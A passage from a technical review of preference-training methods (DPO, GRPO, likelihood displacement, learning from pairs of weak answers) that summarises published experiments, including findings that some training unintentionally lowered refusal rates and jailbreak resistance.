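| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
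| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Some of these falls are harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability moved to versions of "Yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when probability moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

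The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along

vector(selected) − vector(rejected)

and every token whose vector points in that direction gains, whether or not it appears in the pair.

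As an illustration, suppose one direction in this space runs from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so a step of size 1 moves the hidden state towards the affirmative and changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. If "No" started at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, they end at about 53%, 46% and 1%. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown, so the loss has fallen, but most of the lost probability went to "Yes". (The step also changes the tokens' own vectors, which helps "No". The illustration leaves this out.)

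For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. The model has a hidden state at every position in an answer. If s is the sum of these states over the selected text and r is their sum over the rejected text, the score is

CHES = s · r − s · s

A high score predicts that the selected text will lose probability. To test this, the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, were ranked by score, and DPO was run separately on five subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. For every model, selected texts lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring subset, the selected texts became more likely.

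Razin and colleagues also ranked pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and found that it didn't predict displacement. So the overlap between the two pasta summaries is not enough to show that DPO on them would go wrong. Length is a better warning sign. Nearly all the hidden states of current models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected text tends to raise the score. For example, if the rejected text is twice as long as the selected one and r is 2s, the score is positive, but if it is half as long and r is s/2, the score is negative. High-scoring pairs did often have a longer rejected text.

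### Training to refuse that led to compliance

These shifts can have practical consequences. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and DPO trained the model to prefer refusals. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better answer.

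On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Penalising one refusal apparently made the other less likely too, and the probability went to answers that complied. The models had written all these answers themselves just before training, so displacement can occur even when the answers are sampled from the initial model.

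The experiment is close to a worst case because the data contained so many pairs of answers with nearly the same meaning. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless in that setting.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term for the selected text to the loss also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusals fell again. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss, although these pairs cost little to produce. Training on a separate set of human-labeled refusals and non-refusals from many models also avoided displacement.

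### Adding a likelihood term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, provide the best-known evidence for the SFT term. Their loss for each pair is

DPO loss − α × log p(selected | prompt) / length of the selected text

The second term makes the loss depend on the absolute probability of the selected text as well as on its margin over the rejected text. For a forty-token summary with α at 1, the term is 1.45 when the summary's log-probability is −58 and about 1.53 when it is −61, so training now favours the higher log-probability even if the margin is the same.

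Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They paired right solutions with wrong ones and trained one model with each of several methods. When the model had found no right solution to a problem, they used a human-written one as the selected text.

| Training on the first round of solutions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
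| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the right solutions (filtering) | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the right solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO did worse than filtering, but DPO with the likelihood term did much better. The margin over the rejected solutions grew in both cases, but the selected solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term. Filtering made the wrong solutions more likely along with the right ones, as Tajwar and colleagues also observed. On these data, neither raising the probability of the selected solutions nor lowering that of the rejected ones was enough by itself. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards didn't help, so training has to keep raising the former while it lowers the latter.

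Three more rounds, each using new solutions from the latest version of the model, raised accuracy to 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%. The model dates from 2023 and scores far below current models, but the comparison of losses doesn't depend on the absolute scores.

The term protects the probability of only one answer and doesn't control where the remaining probability goes. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests that choosing pairs with less similar answers can work better than adding the term.

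### Penalising less where right and wrong answers agree

GRPO has a related problem. When it penalizes a whole wrong solution, it also penalizes the correct steps which that solution shares with right ones. The right solutions may then gain little or no probability from training, a failure called lazy likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extended the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and defined a score to identify harmful tokens before the weights change.

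Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, reduce the penalty on individual tokens. Their starting point is a formula for the model's last layer, which turns a hidden state x into logits. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, then for any two tokens

overlap of their gradients = (δ₁ · δ₂) × (x₁ · x₂)

So a penalty on one token can disturb another more when their hidden states are alike. The method works as follows:

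1. It collects hidden states from the right answers to a problem and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation.
2. For each token in a wrong answer, it measures how much of the hidden state lies outside those directions. This is the residual.
3. It rescales the residuals to between 0 and 1. Tokens with the largest residuals receive the full penalty, and those with the smallest receive a fixed fraction of it.

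Lin and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with the penalty-heavy training of Zhu, Xia and colleagues, which gives less weight to right answers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Penalty-heavy training | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

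ResRL did best with every model, but the paper's headline gain of 9.4% over penalty-heavy training is a relative figure for the 4-billion-parameter model. The absolute gain was 4.9 points for that model and 1.1 and 2.8 points for the other two. The gains were also uneven. On MATH500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% after ResRL, the same as before training, while GRPO raised it to 79.9%. ResRL also adjusts the reward for length, so the residuals may not account for the whole difference.

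The measure has a weakness at the point where an answer first goes wrong. If a right and a wrong solution share their opening steps, the model's hidden state is the same in both just before they diverge. The residual is then small, so the method may reduce the penalty on the first wrong token. The first factor in the formula could distinguish this token from the correct one, but the method leaves that factor out.

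### When every sampled answer is wrong

All these remedies need a right or selected answer to protect, and on a hard problem there may be none. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all the answers in a GRPO group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO doesn't update the model on the problems where it has the most to learn.

The alternative of penalising all eight may help the right answer only slightly. If the penalties completely removed a wrong answer with a probability of 20% and the other answers gained in proportion, the right answer would rise from 1% to only 1.25%. With softmax updates it would probably gain less, since most of the gain would go to the most likely remaining answers, which are also wrong.

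*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a penalty as "directionless repulsion". The phrase comes from an automated search in which agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview proposed 63 variants of GRPO and tested them on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When every answer in a group was wrong, one variant gave well-formed answers an advantage of −0.5 and badly formatted ones −2. The analysis after the run attributed the model's drift to the uniform penalty. A later variant handled format separately and compared the wrong answers with one another, using the model's uncertainty about each token.

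The scores don't support that diagnosis. GRPO scored 47.8 overall, the uniform penalty 49.9, and the supposed correction 49.0. These differences are small, since one AIME problem changes the overall score by two thirds of a point. Xia and colleagues say such diagnoses are hypotheses, not controlled findings.

A direct test gives the idea more support. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, first looked for differences among wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared problems that it soon solved for the first time with problems that it kept failing. Before the first success, the model's wrong answers showed more uncertainty near the beginning. To measure this, they estimate at each token how many continuations the model is effectively choosing between, and compute

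d = average over the first fifth of the answer / average over the whole answer

If the model chooses among an average of three continuations at the start and two overall, d is 1.5.

Their method, NAPO, leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains a right answer. In an all-wrong group, it sets

advantage = −(d − smallest d in the group) / (largest d − smallest d)

Four wrong answers with d at 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 would receive advantages of 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −1. Counterintuitively, the heaviest penalty falls on the wrong answer that looks closest to correct. The reasoning is that a penalty has more effect where the model is undecided, because other continuations are also fairly likely and the penalty can redirect the model to one of them.

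The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try, or at least once in 256 tries.

| Training | AIME 2024, 1 try | AIME 2024, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 73.3 | 3.1 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 28.3 | 70.0 | 13.5 | 46.7 |
| Penalty-heavy training | 15.2 | 56.7 | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| NAPO | 29.9 | 80.0 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

At 256 tries, NAPO leads GRPO by three problems in one comparison and two in the other. Its lead over a uniform penalty is much larger. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.1, the model's first-try accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 20 points lower than with NAPO. GRPO, which ignores such groups, was less than 2 points behind NAPO, so even a mild uniform penalty was far worse than no penalty. With an advantage of −1, the model was 30 points behind NAPO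 at 256 tries.

This agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found for Reinforce. Harder problems may also explain why penalty-heavy training did much worse here than for Zhu, Xia and colleagues, since the model's initial success rate on these problems was below 20%.

It is less clear that early uncertainty is the right way to grade the penalties. The controls gave every answer the same penalty, and none shuffled NAPO's penalties at random among the answers in a group. Each method was also trained only once. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO beat GRPO on AIME 2024 at 256 tries, 37.8% to 33.3%, but lost on AIME 2025, 13.3% to 20.0%. On programming problems, a similar measure had about a 61% chance of ranking a problem that was soon solved above one that stayed unsolved, compared with 50% for random ranking.

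### Which rejected answers teach most

If an easy negative causes squeezing, a more plausible wrong answer should be a better negative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tests this by training a model to write such answers. The researchers reversed the usual reward, so that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was rewarded most for solutions with a wrong final answer but a proper format and convincing reasoning. They then ran DPO on three models already trained with GRPO, using the models' own correct solutions as the preferred answers. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

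| Rejected texts for DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Ordinary wrong solutions | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible wrong solutions improved on GRPO by only 0.24 to 0.55 points, which could easily be noise. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but these averages don't support that figure. Ordinary wrong solutions made all three models worse, which is a clearer result. An automatic annotator found mostly logical errors in the ordinary solutions and mostly errors of knowledge, such as a misquoted theorem, in the plausible ones. Pairs with a plausible wrong solution may direct the penalty at the mistake, because the rest of the solution resembles a good one.

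*How Much Do LLMs Learn from Negative Examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), which the paper cites, supports the same conclusion with evidence on near misses. Both results appear to conflict with the refusal experiment, in which pairs of similar answers caused the damage, perhaps because two refusals hardly differ in what matters, whereas a checker can confirm the difference between a right solution and a nearly right one. A useful rejected text probably has to be likely enough to avoid squeezing and still differ from the selected text in the model's hidden states. None of these studies varied both properties together.

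Near misses also make labelling errors more harmful. When the researchers no longer required the plausible solutions to be wrong, some rejected texts could be correct. DPO applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 27.0%. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.5%.

### Whether rejected text in the prompt avoids the problem

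In-context training uses the rejected text only as input, and its loss directly raises the probability of the selected text. In the first softmax case, an SFT step of size 1 towards answer 2 changes the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 32%, 59% and 9%. There is no penalty on the rejected text that could shift probability to an unwanted answer the model already favours. The loss on a pair also cannot fall while its selected text becomes less likely.

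This protection applies only to revisions, which the loss trains directly. The selected text's probability as a first answer may rise, stay the same or fall. The loss also doesn't control the rejected text's probability, which may rise along with the selected text's, as it does under filtering. Methods that combine the two uses of rejected text, such as SRPO and ReAPO, also push down the rejected text's probability, so they carry some of the same risks.

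Placing a failed answer in the prompt also doesn't solve the all-wrong case by itself. Supervised training still needs a selected text, and GRPO still gives zero advantages if every revision fails. A failed answer can help if it makes a success more likely, as it did in ReflectRL and in the programming experiment by Chen and colleagues. In both cases, though, much of the useful information came from outside the model.

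## Whether pairs teach a direction of improvement or only a filter

Even if a penalty moves probability to the right answers, the model may write nothing better than it could before. Training on pairs may act only as a filter, making the better of the model's existing answers more common. Or it may teach a direction, a change that improves weak and strong answers alike. The extrapolation claim requires a direction, because the model could keep applying that change to go beyond the best text in its training data.

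### What an ideal reviser learns from independent answers

Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt independently and a judge picks one. The chance of getting a pair in which y is selected and y′ is rejected is proportional to

p(y) × p(y′) × P(y beats y′)

In-context training fits the distribution of y when y′ is in the prompt. For a given y′, the factor p(y′) is the same for every y, so it cancels:

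p(y | prompt, rejected y′) = p(y) × P(y beats y′) / Σ p(z) × P(z beats y′)

The sum runs over all possible answers z. The rejected text now appears only in the chance of beating it, and in the Bradley–Terry model that chance depends only on its reward. The ideal reviser therefore responds to how good the draft is and ignores what is wrong with it. If the weight-loss summary gave way to an equally good summary with a different fault, the reviser would write exactly the same mix of new summaries. (The rewards in PIT and SRPO likewise depend on the draft only through its quality.)

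A small calculation, made up for illustration and not taken from a published study, shows how much such a reviser can gain. A model gives one of three equally likely answers to a prompt, with Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The calculation assumes that the model writes both answers in each pair independently, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the model fits unlimited data perfectly. It also assumes that nothing carries over from one answer or prompt to another. DPO uses the model before training as its reference model.

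| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Filtering | 20% | 33% | 47% | 1.27 |
| In-context, shown the worst answer | 24% | 35% | 42% | 1.18 |
| In-context, shown the best answer | 13% | 30% | 56% | 1.43 |
| In-context, revising endlessly | 17% | 32% | 51% | 1.35 |
| DPO with β at 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 |

The reviser does worse than a model trained by filtering when its draft is the worst answer, which almost any other answer beats. It does better when its draft is the best answer, although 44% of its revisions are then worse than the draft.

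Repeated revision doesn't help much. If the first draft comes from the untrained model, the mean reward is 1.31 after one revision, 1.34 after two, and about 1.35 from then on. Each revision depends only on the quality of the previous answer, so the first draft soon stops mattering and the mix of answers settles. A second round of filtering on new answers would bring the mean reward to 1.52.

DPO's lead in the table depends on β. With β at 0.5 its mean reward would be 1.85, and at 0.1 it would be almost exactly 2. In-context training has no such setting. Even a draft far better than all three answers would raise the reviser's mean reward only to 1.58, with the same mix of answers that DPO produces with β at 1.

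None of these methods can exceed a reward of 2, because the model has no fourth answer to write. In this idealised setting, they are all filters of different strengths. Any improvement beyond filtering has to come from how a real network generalises or from pairs made differently.

### Pairs made by editing

If an editor wrote the selected text by correcting the rejected one, the two texts are not independent. Let q(y | y′) be the chance that the editor turns y′ into y. The ideal reviser then learns

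p(y | prompt, draft y′) ∝ q(y | y′) × P(y beats y′)

and q depends on the wording of the draft. An editor would delete the assumption about weight loss from one summary and add a missing detail to another, so a reviser has to read the draft to predict the correction.

A model trained on small corrections may also learn to repeat them. Suppose every draft in the training data has three to six faults and the editor always removes one, leaving two to five. A model that has learned to remove a fault could keep revising its own output until none is left, even though no training text was free of faults. But the same data would fit a model that has learned to write texts with two to five faults, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

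The revisers trained on independently written pairs showed little sign of learning a change they could apply repeatedly. PIT's later revisions did not reliably improve on its first, and SRPO's printed example stopped changing after one revision. These results are roughly what the calculation predicts, but they would look the same if the task needed only one correction.

### Matching designs that are nearly alike

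Editing takes a lot of work, but a large enough collection of independent examples will contain some that happen to be similar. *Implicitly Guided Design with PropEn* (Tagasovska, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2024) matches similar examples into worse-to-better pairs to improve physical designs such as aircraft wing sections and antibodies. The method doesn't involve a language model, but the paper has the clearest mathematical account of how such pairs can teach a direction of improvement.

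They start with designs whose quality someone has measured. They pair each design x with every design x′ that is close to it and somewhat better:

distance(x, x′)² ≤ Δx and 0 < quality(x′) − quality(x) ≤ Δy

A few hundred designs can yield many thousands of pairs, because one design can appear in many of them. A network then learns to output the better design, x′, when given the worse one, x, which is in-context training with the worse design as the only input. To improve a new design, the network takes it as input, then takes each output as its next input until the output stops changing.

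With a squared-error loss, the best output for x is the average of its better neighbours. If the designs lie evenly around x and the neighbourhood is small, the better ones fill the uphill half of it. Their sideways differences from x cancel out, so the average step points along the gradient of quality. Tagasovska and colleagues prove this for data spread uniformly around x. The network learns an approximate gradient without anyone training a model to predict quality.

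Real data are seldom so even. If most of the better neighbours lie to one side, the average step leans that way. For this case they prove a weaker result, in which every pair must differ in quality by at least δ. The step still points within 90° of the gradient if

Δx < 2δ / λ

where λ limits how fast the slope of the quality function can change. A smaller Δx or a larger δ makes the direction more accurate, but leaves fewer pairs to train on. A developer can also add a loss term, with weight β, for reproducing the original design. This divides the length of each step by 1 + β.

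The same formula limits the method, because an average of training designs can't lie outside the region those designs span. The best design in the data also has no better neighbour, so no pair starts from it. Tagasovska and colleagues see staying close to the data as an advantage. They prove that the proposed designs are nearly as probable as the training data, whereas methods that follow a separate quality predictor can end up with unrealistic designs that score well.

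### How well PropEn worked

In tests on two artificial problems with 100 or 200 training points, the plain version of PropEn improved 85% to 94% of new starting points. A similar network guided by a quality predictor improved about half. Repeated steps led some different starting points to the same design. On one problem, every design was distinct after the first step, but only 56% to 80% were distinct at the end.

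For wing sections, the aim was to increase lift relative to drag. Trained on 500 examples, PropEn improved 96% of the designs it was given, compared with 60% for the guided network. With 200 examples, PropEn improved 39% and the guided network 7%. PropEn's success rate therefore fell by more than half, even though the method is meant for small datasets.

The laboratory test used antibodies, proteins that bind to a chosen target. Of 93 PropEn designs, 94.6% bound to the target and 34.4% bound more tightly than the antibody they started from. For the best of the other methods, a guided diffusion model, 22.6% of designs bound more tightly. But the two methods were tested on different sets of starting antibodies. On the four they had in common, 6 of 30 PropEn designs (20%) and 19 of 84 diffusion designs (22.6%) bound more tightly. PropEn produced no improvement for four of its eight starting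 antibodies, including the cancer drug Herceptin.

These measures compare each design with its starting point. They support the revision claim for designs but give little evidence about extrapolation, because an improved design may still be worse than the best one in the training data. Tagasovska and colleagues note that the method improves only one property at a time and depends on a sensible measure of distance.

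For text, that measure is hard to find. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a summary, while two summaries with few words in common may be equally good. Aligner's editors were told to change as little as possible, which serves a similar purpose by keeping the corrected text close to the draft. Near-identical pairs may suit revisers better than DPO, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs with very similar hidden states can cause likelihood displacement.

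### Learning from two weak answers

The strongest evidence that pairs teach language models a direction of improvement comes from DPO on mediocre, independently written answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even when both are no better than what it already writes. Learning to prefer the selected answer should then help even though imitating it should not.

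In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback pairs from which every answer by a strong model had been removed. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

A second experiment used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold sections in an answer. When Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include bold sections, it wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on answers it had written when told to use an exact number of sections. The table shows how many sections it wrote after each kind of training.

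| Training | Sections in selected text | Sections in rejected text | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections made the model write fewer sections than before. DPO with those same answers as the chosen texts and two-section answers as the rejected texts made it write 81.1 sections. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced this to 1.1, fewer than in either kind of training text, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect. So the model moved in the direction from the rejected answers to the chosen ones and went beyond both, which no filter on the training texts could have made it do.

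It is harder to explain why the model wrote 24.6 sections after SFT on answers with nine. This result shows that the model can overshoot without any rejected text, so the size of the jump to 81.1 may be partly due to how easily this model starts repeating a format. The reversed pairs and the equal pairs are better evidence than that size on whether pairs teach a direction.

A third experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Because it had written all the preferred answers itself, none could be better than what it already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The order of the results fits the hypothesis, but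 a gain of 0.4 points is tiny compared with the increase in bold sections.

### Matching a much more expensive dataset

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe from Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's preference data contain answers by models with up to about 72 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Without anyone judging the individual pairs, they replaced every selected answer with one from a small model and every rejected answer with one from a still smaller model of the same family.

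The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the selected answers | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset did as well as the original one. Its lead of 0.4 points means little because its score of 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, though the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best run. The result did not depend on the starting model or on DPO. The same recipe raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, brought Tülu to 62.4.

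Model size was also a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a score of 62.9.

The average scores don't show that some of the gain is ordinary learning from better text. On the MATH problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 moved it towards a stronger model's score. Other benchmarks are better evidence that pairs teach a direction of improvement, because Tülu improved on them even though it already outscored the Qwen models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, and training raised Tülu from 71.3 to 78.6. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2, and training on pairs from it raised Tülu from 76.0 to 79.8.

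On these tests the trained model did better than both the model that wrote its selected answers and its own earlier version. This satisfies the extrapolation claim relative to the training pairs, but it doesn't show that the model can now write answers it couldn't write before. A model can also raise its average by more often giving good answers that it used to give only occasionally, as *DeepSeekMath* found for GRPO. Tülu was built on the original Llama 3.1 8B model. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 83.7 on GSM8K, so the original probably already had the ability.

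### How large the difference has to be

To find out what makes a good pair, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each possible combination of two Qwen 2.5 models, using all seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for 21 datasets in total. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's score after training rose with the average rating gap between selected and rejected answers up to about 0.55, and wider gaps brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

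The quality of the selected answers mattered less with DPO. SFT on these answers helped only if they came from a model stronger than Tülu, and stronger models helped more. DPO with selected answers from the 3-billion-parameter model brought a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. Quality still had some effect on DPO, since selected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model brought a smaller gain than the size of their gap would predict.

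Two combinations made Tülu worse. In both, the selected answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected answers came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Training lowered the probability of both answers in each pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that such pairs penalise good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own. If so, a correctly labelled pair can still harm a model when the rejected answer is much better than what the model writes itself.

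### Why the difference can help when both teachers are weak

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A vector θ* gives the right boundary, and another vector θ₀ represents the student. The inputs x are random and spread evenly in all directions, so accuracy depends only on the angle between a model's vector and θ*. Two teachers with vectors θ_c and θ_r label each input, and the student learns to prefer the first teacher's label y_c to the second's, y_r. The loss is

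−[log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)]

Its gradient is −(y_c − y_r)x. The student's own prediction has cancelled out, and inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The better teacher is more closely aligned with θ*, so v has a positive component along θ* even if both teachers are poor. Imitating the better teacher would instead move the student towards that teacher's mistakes.

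The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. A short period of training improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in v)

In a space with many dimensions, two random errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

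The theorem concerns the sign of the change in accuracy, and the change can be very small. If the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's best possible accuracy is about 80.2% by the same formulas. Training for twice as long as it takes to reach that accuracy would cancel the gain. With unlimited training, the student would become v, whose accuracy of about 57% is lower than either teacher's.

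Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in training length for this reason. Their language models gained several points, far more than the example suggests. The theorem therefore explains how weak pairs can help, but not why they helped so much. The assumption that errors are unrelated may also fail for language models, which often learn from similar text and make similar mistakes.

### A direction without a stopping point

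The model that wrote 81 sections turned nearly every word into a heading. This counts as an improvement on Geng and colleagues' measure, where more sections are always better, but it ruined the answers by any ordinary standard.

The training pairs contained nothing that could have prevented the model from writing too many sections. Their answers had two or three sections, the answer with more sections was never the rejected one, and the loss depended only on these pairs. DPO apparently strengthened the model's tendency to start a new heading, which acts at every point in an answer. A person who saw that three sections beat two might guess that five would be better still, but would know that eighty would be absurd.

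This is good evidence that pairs can teach a direction, but it also shows that a direction doesn't include a stopping point. An ideal reviser trained on independent pairs settles into a fixed mix of answers, and PropEn settles on designs that resemble its training data. In DPO, only the reference model limits how far the trained model moves, and that limit evidently wasn't strong enough here. SRPO's fixed target for the margin limits how far each pair can push the model, but it doesn't identify the best number of sections.

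Geng and colleagues did not train a reviser on these pairs. Such a reviser might have learned either to add one section to any draft or to always write three sections, and both rules would fit the data equally well. A rule of adding as many sections as possible would fit badly, because every selected text had exactly three.

A direction can also include changes that nobody chose along with those a developer wants. After training on the best weak dataset, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so in this respect the pairs pointed the wrong way. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than its smaller version, and Tülu's resistance still fell to 82.0 after training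 on their answers. With the original Tülu 3 data, it fell to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which all these datasets share, may be partly responsible.

### Later tests of weak pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to models that reason at length. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia on two datasets of paired solutions to mathematics problems. In the first, the selected solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, and nobody had checked the answers. The second paired right and wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1. DPO gave similar gains with both datasets. SFT on the selected solutions improved the model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

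When Lee and colleagues used stronger and stronger models to write the selected solutions, accuracy in mathematics barely changed, but scores in science and programming, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily. This would be expected if the model was learning general habits of reasoning from the pairs. A judge model also rated how well each step in a solution followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose solutions differed most in this rating worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

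Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis less well. They paired solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model had written to the same 3,500 problems, in every combination of right and wrong. The Nemotron model started at about 71.1% in mathematics. It reached 73.0% when trained to prefer right solutions to wrong ones, and 71.9%, the lowest result, when trained to prefer one wrong solution to another. Its score rose even when it was trained to prefer wrong solutions to right ones.

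If the pairs improved the model by teaching it correctness, reversing them should have done harm, as reversed pairs did for Geng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But the same model wrote all these solutions, and there is no obvious reason why its wrong solutions would contain better reasoning than its right ones. DPO may also have helped in some general way, regardless of which text was marked as preferred. The differences are also small enough that chance could have affected them.

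Training on weak pairs has also made a model worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) combines what a model learns from several pairs of weak models. One pair came from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7-billion-parameter version's answers to the 3-billion-parameter version's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts, by 1.3 points. The paper also checks the answers from seven pairs of models against known solutions. The larger model was right more often in all seven, but only 17.6% to 23.6% of the answer pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In most of the others, both were wrong.

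### When the difference is mostly style

The most direct challenge is Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If the same model always writes the selected answers and another always writes the rejected ones, every habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Let c be the share of selected answers with some feature, such as a bulleted list, and r the share of rejected answers with it. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess which answer was selected with an accuracy of

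1/2 + |c − r| / 2

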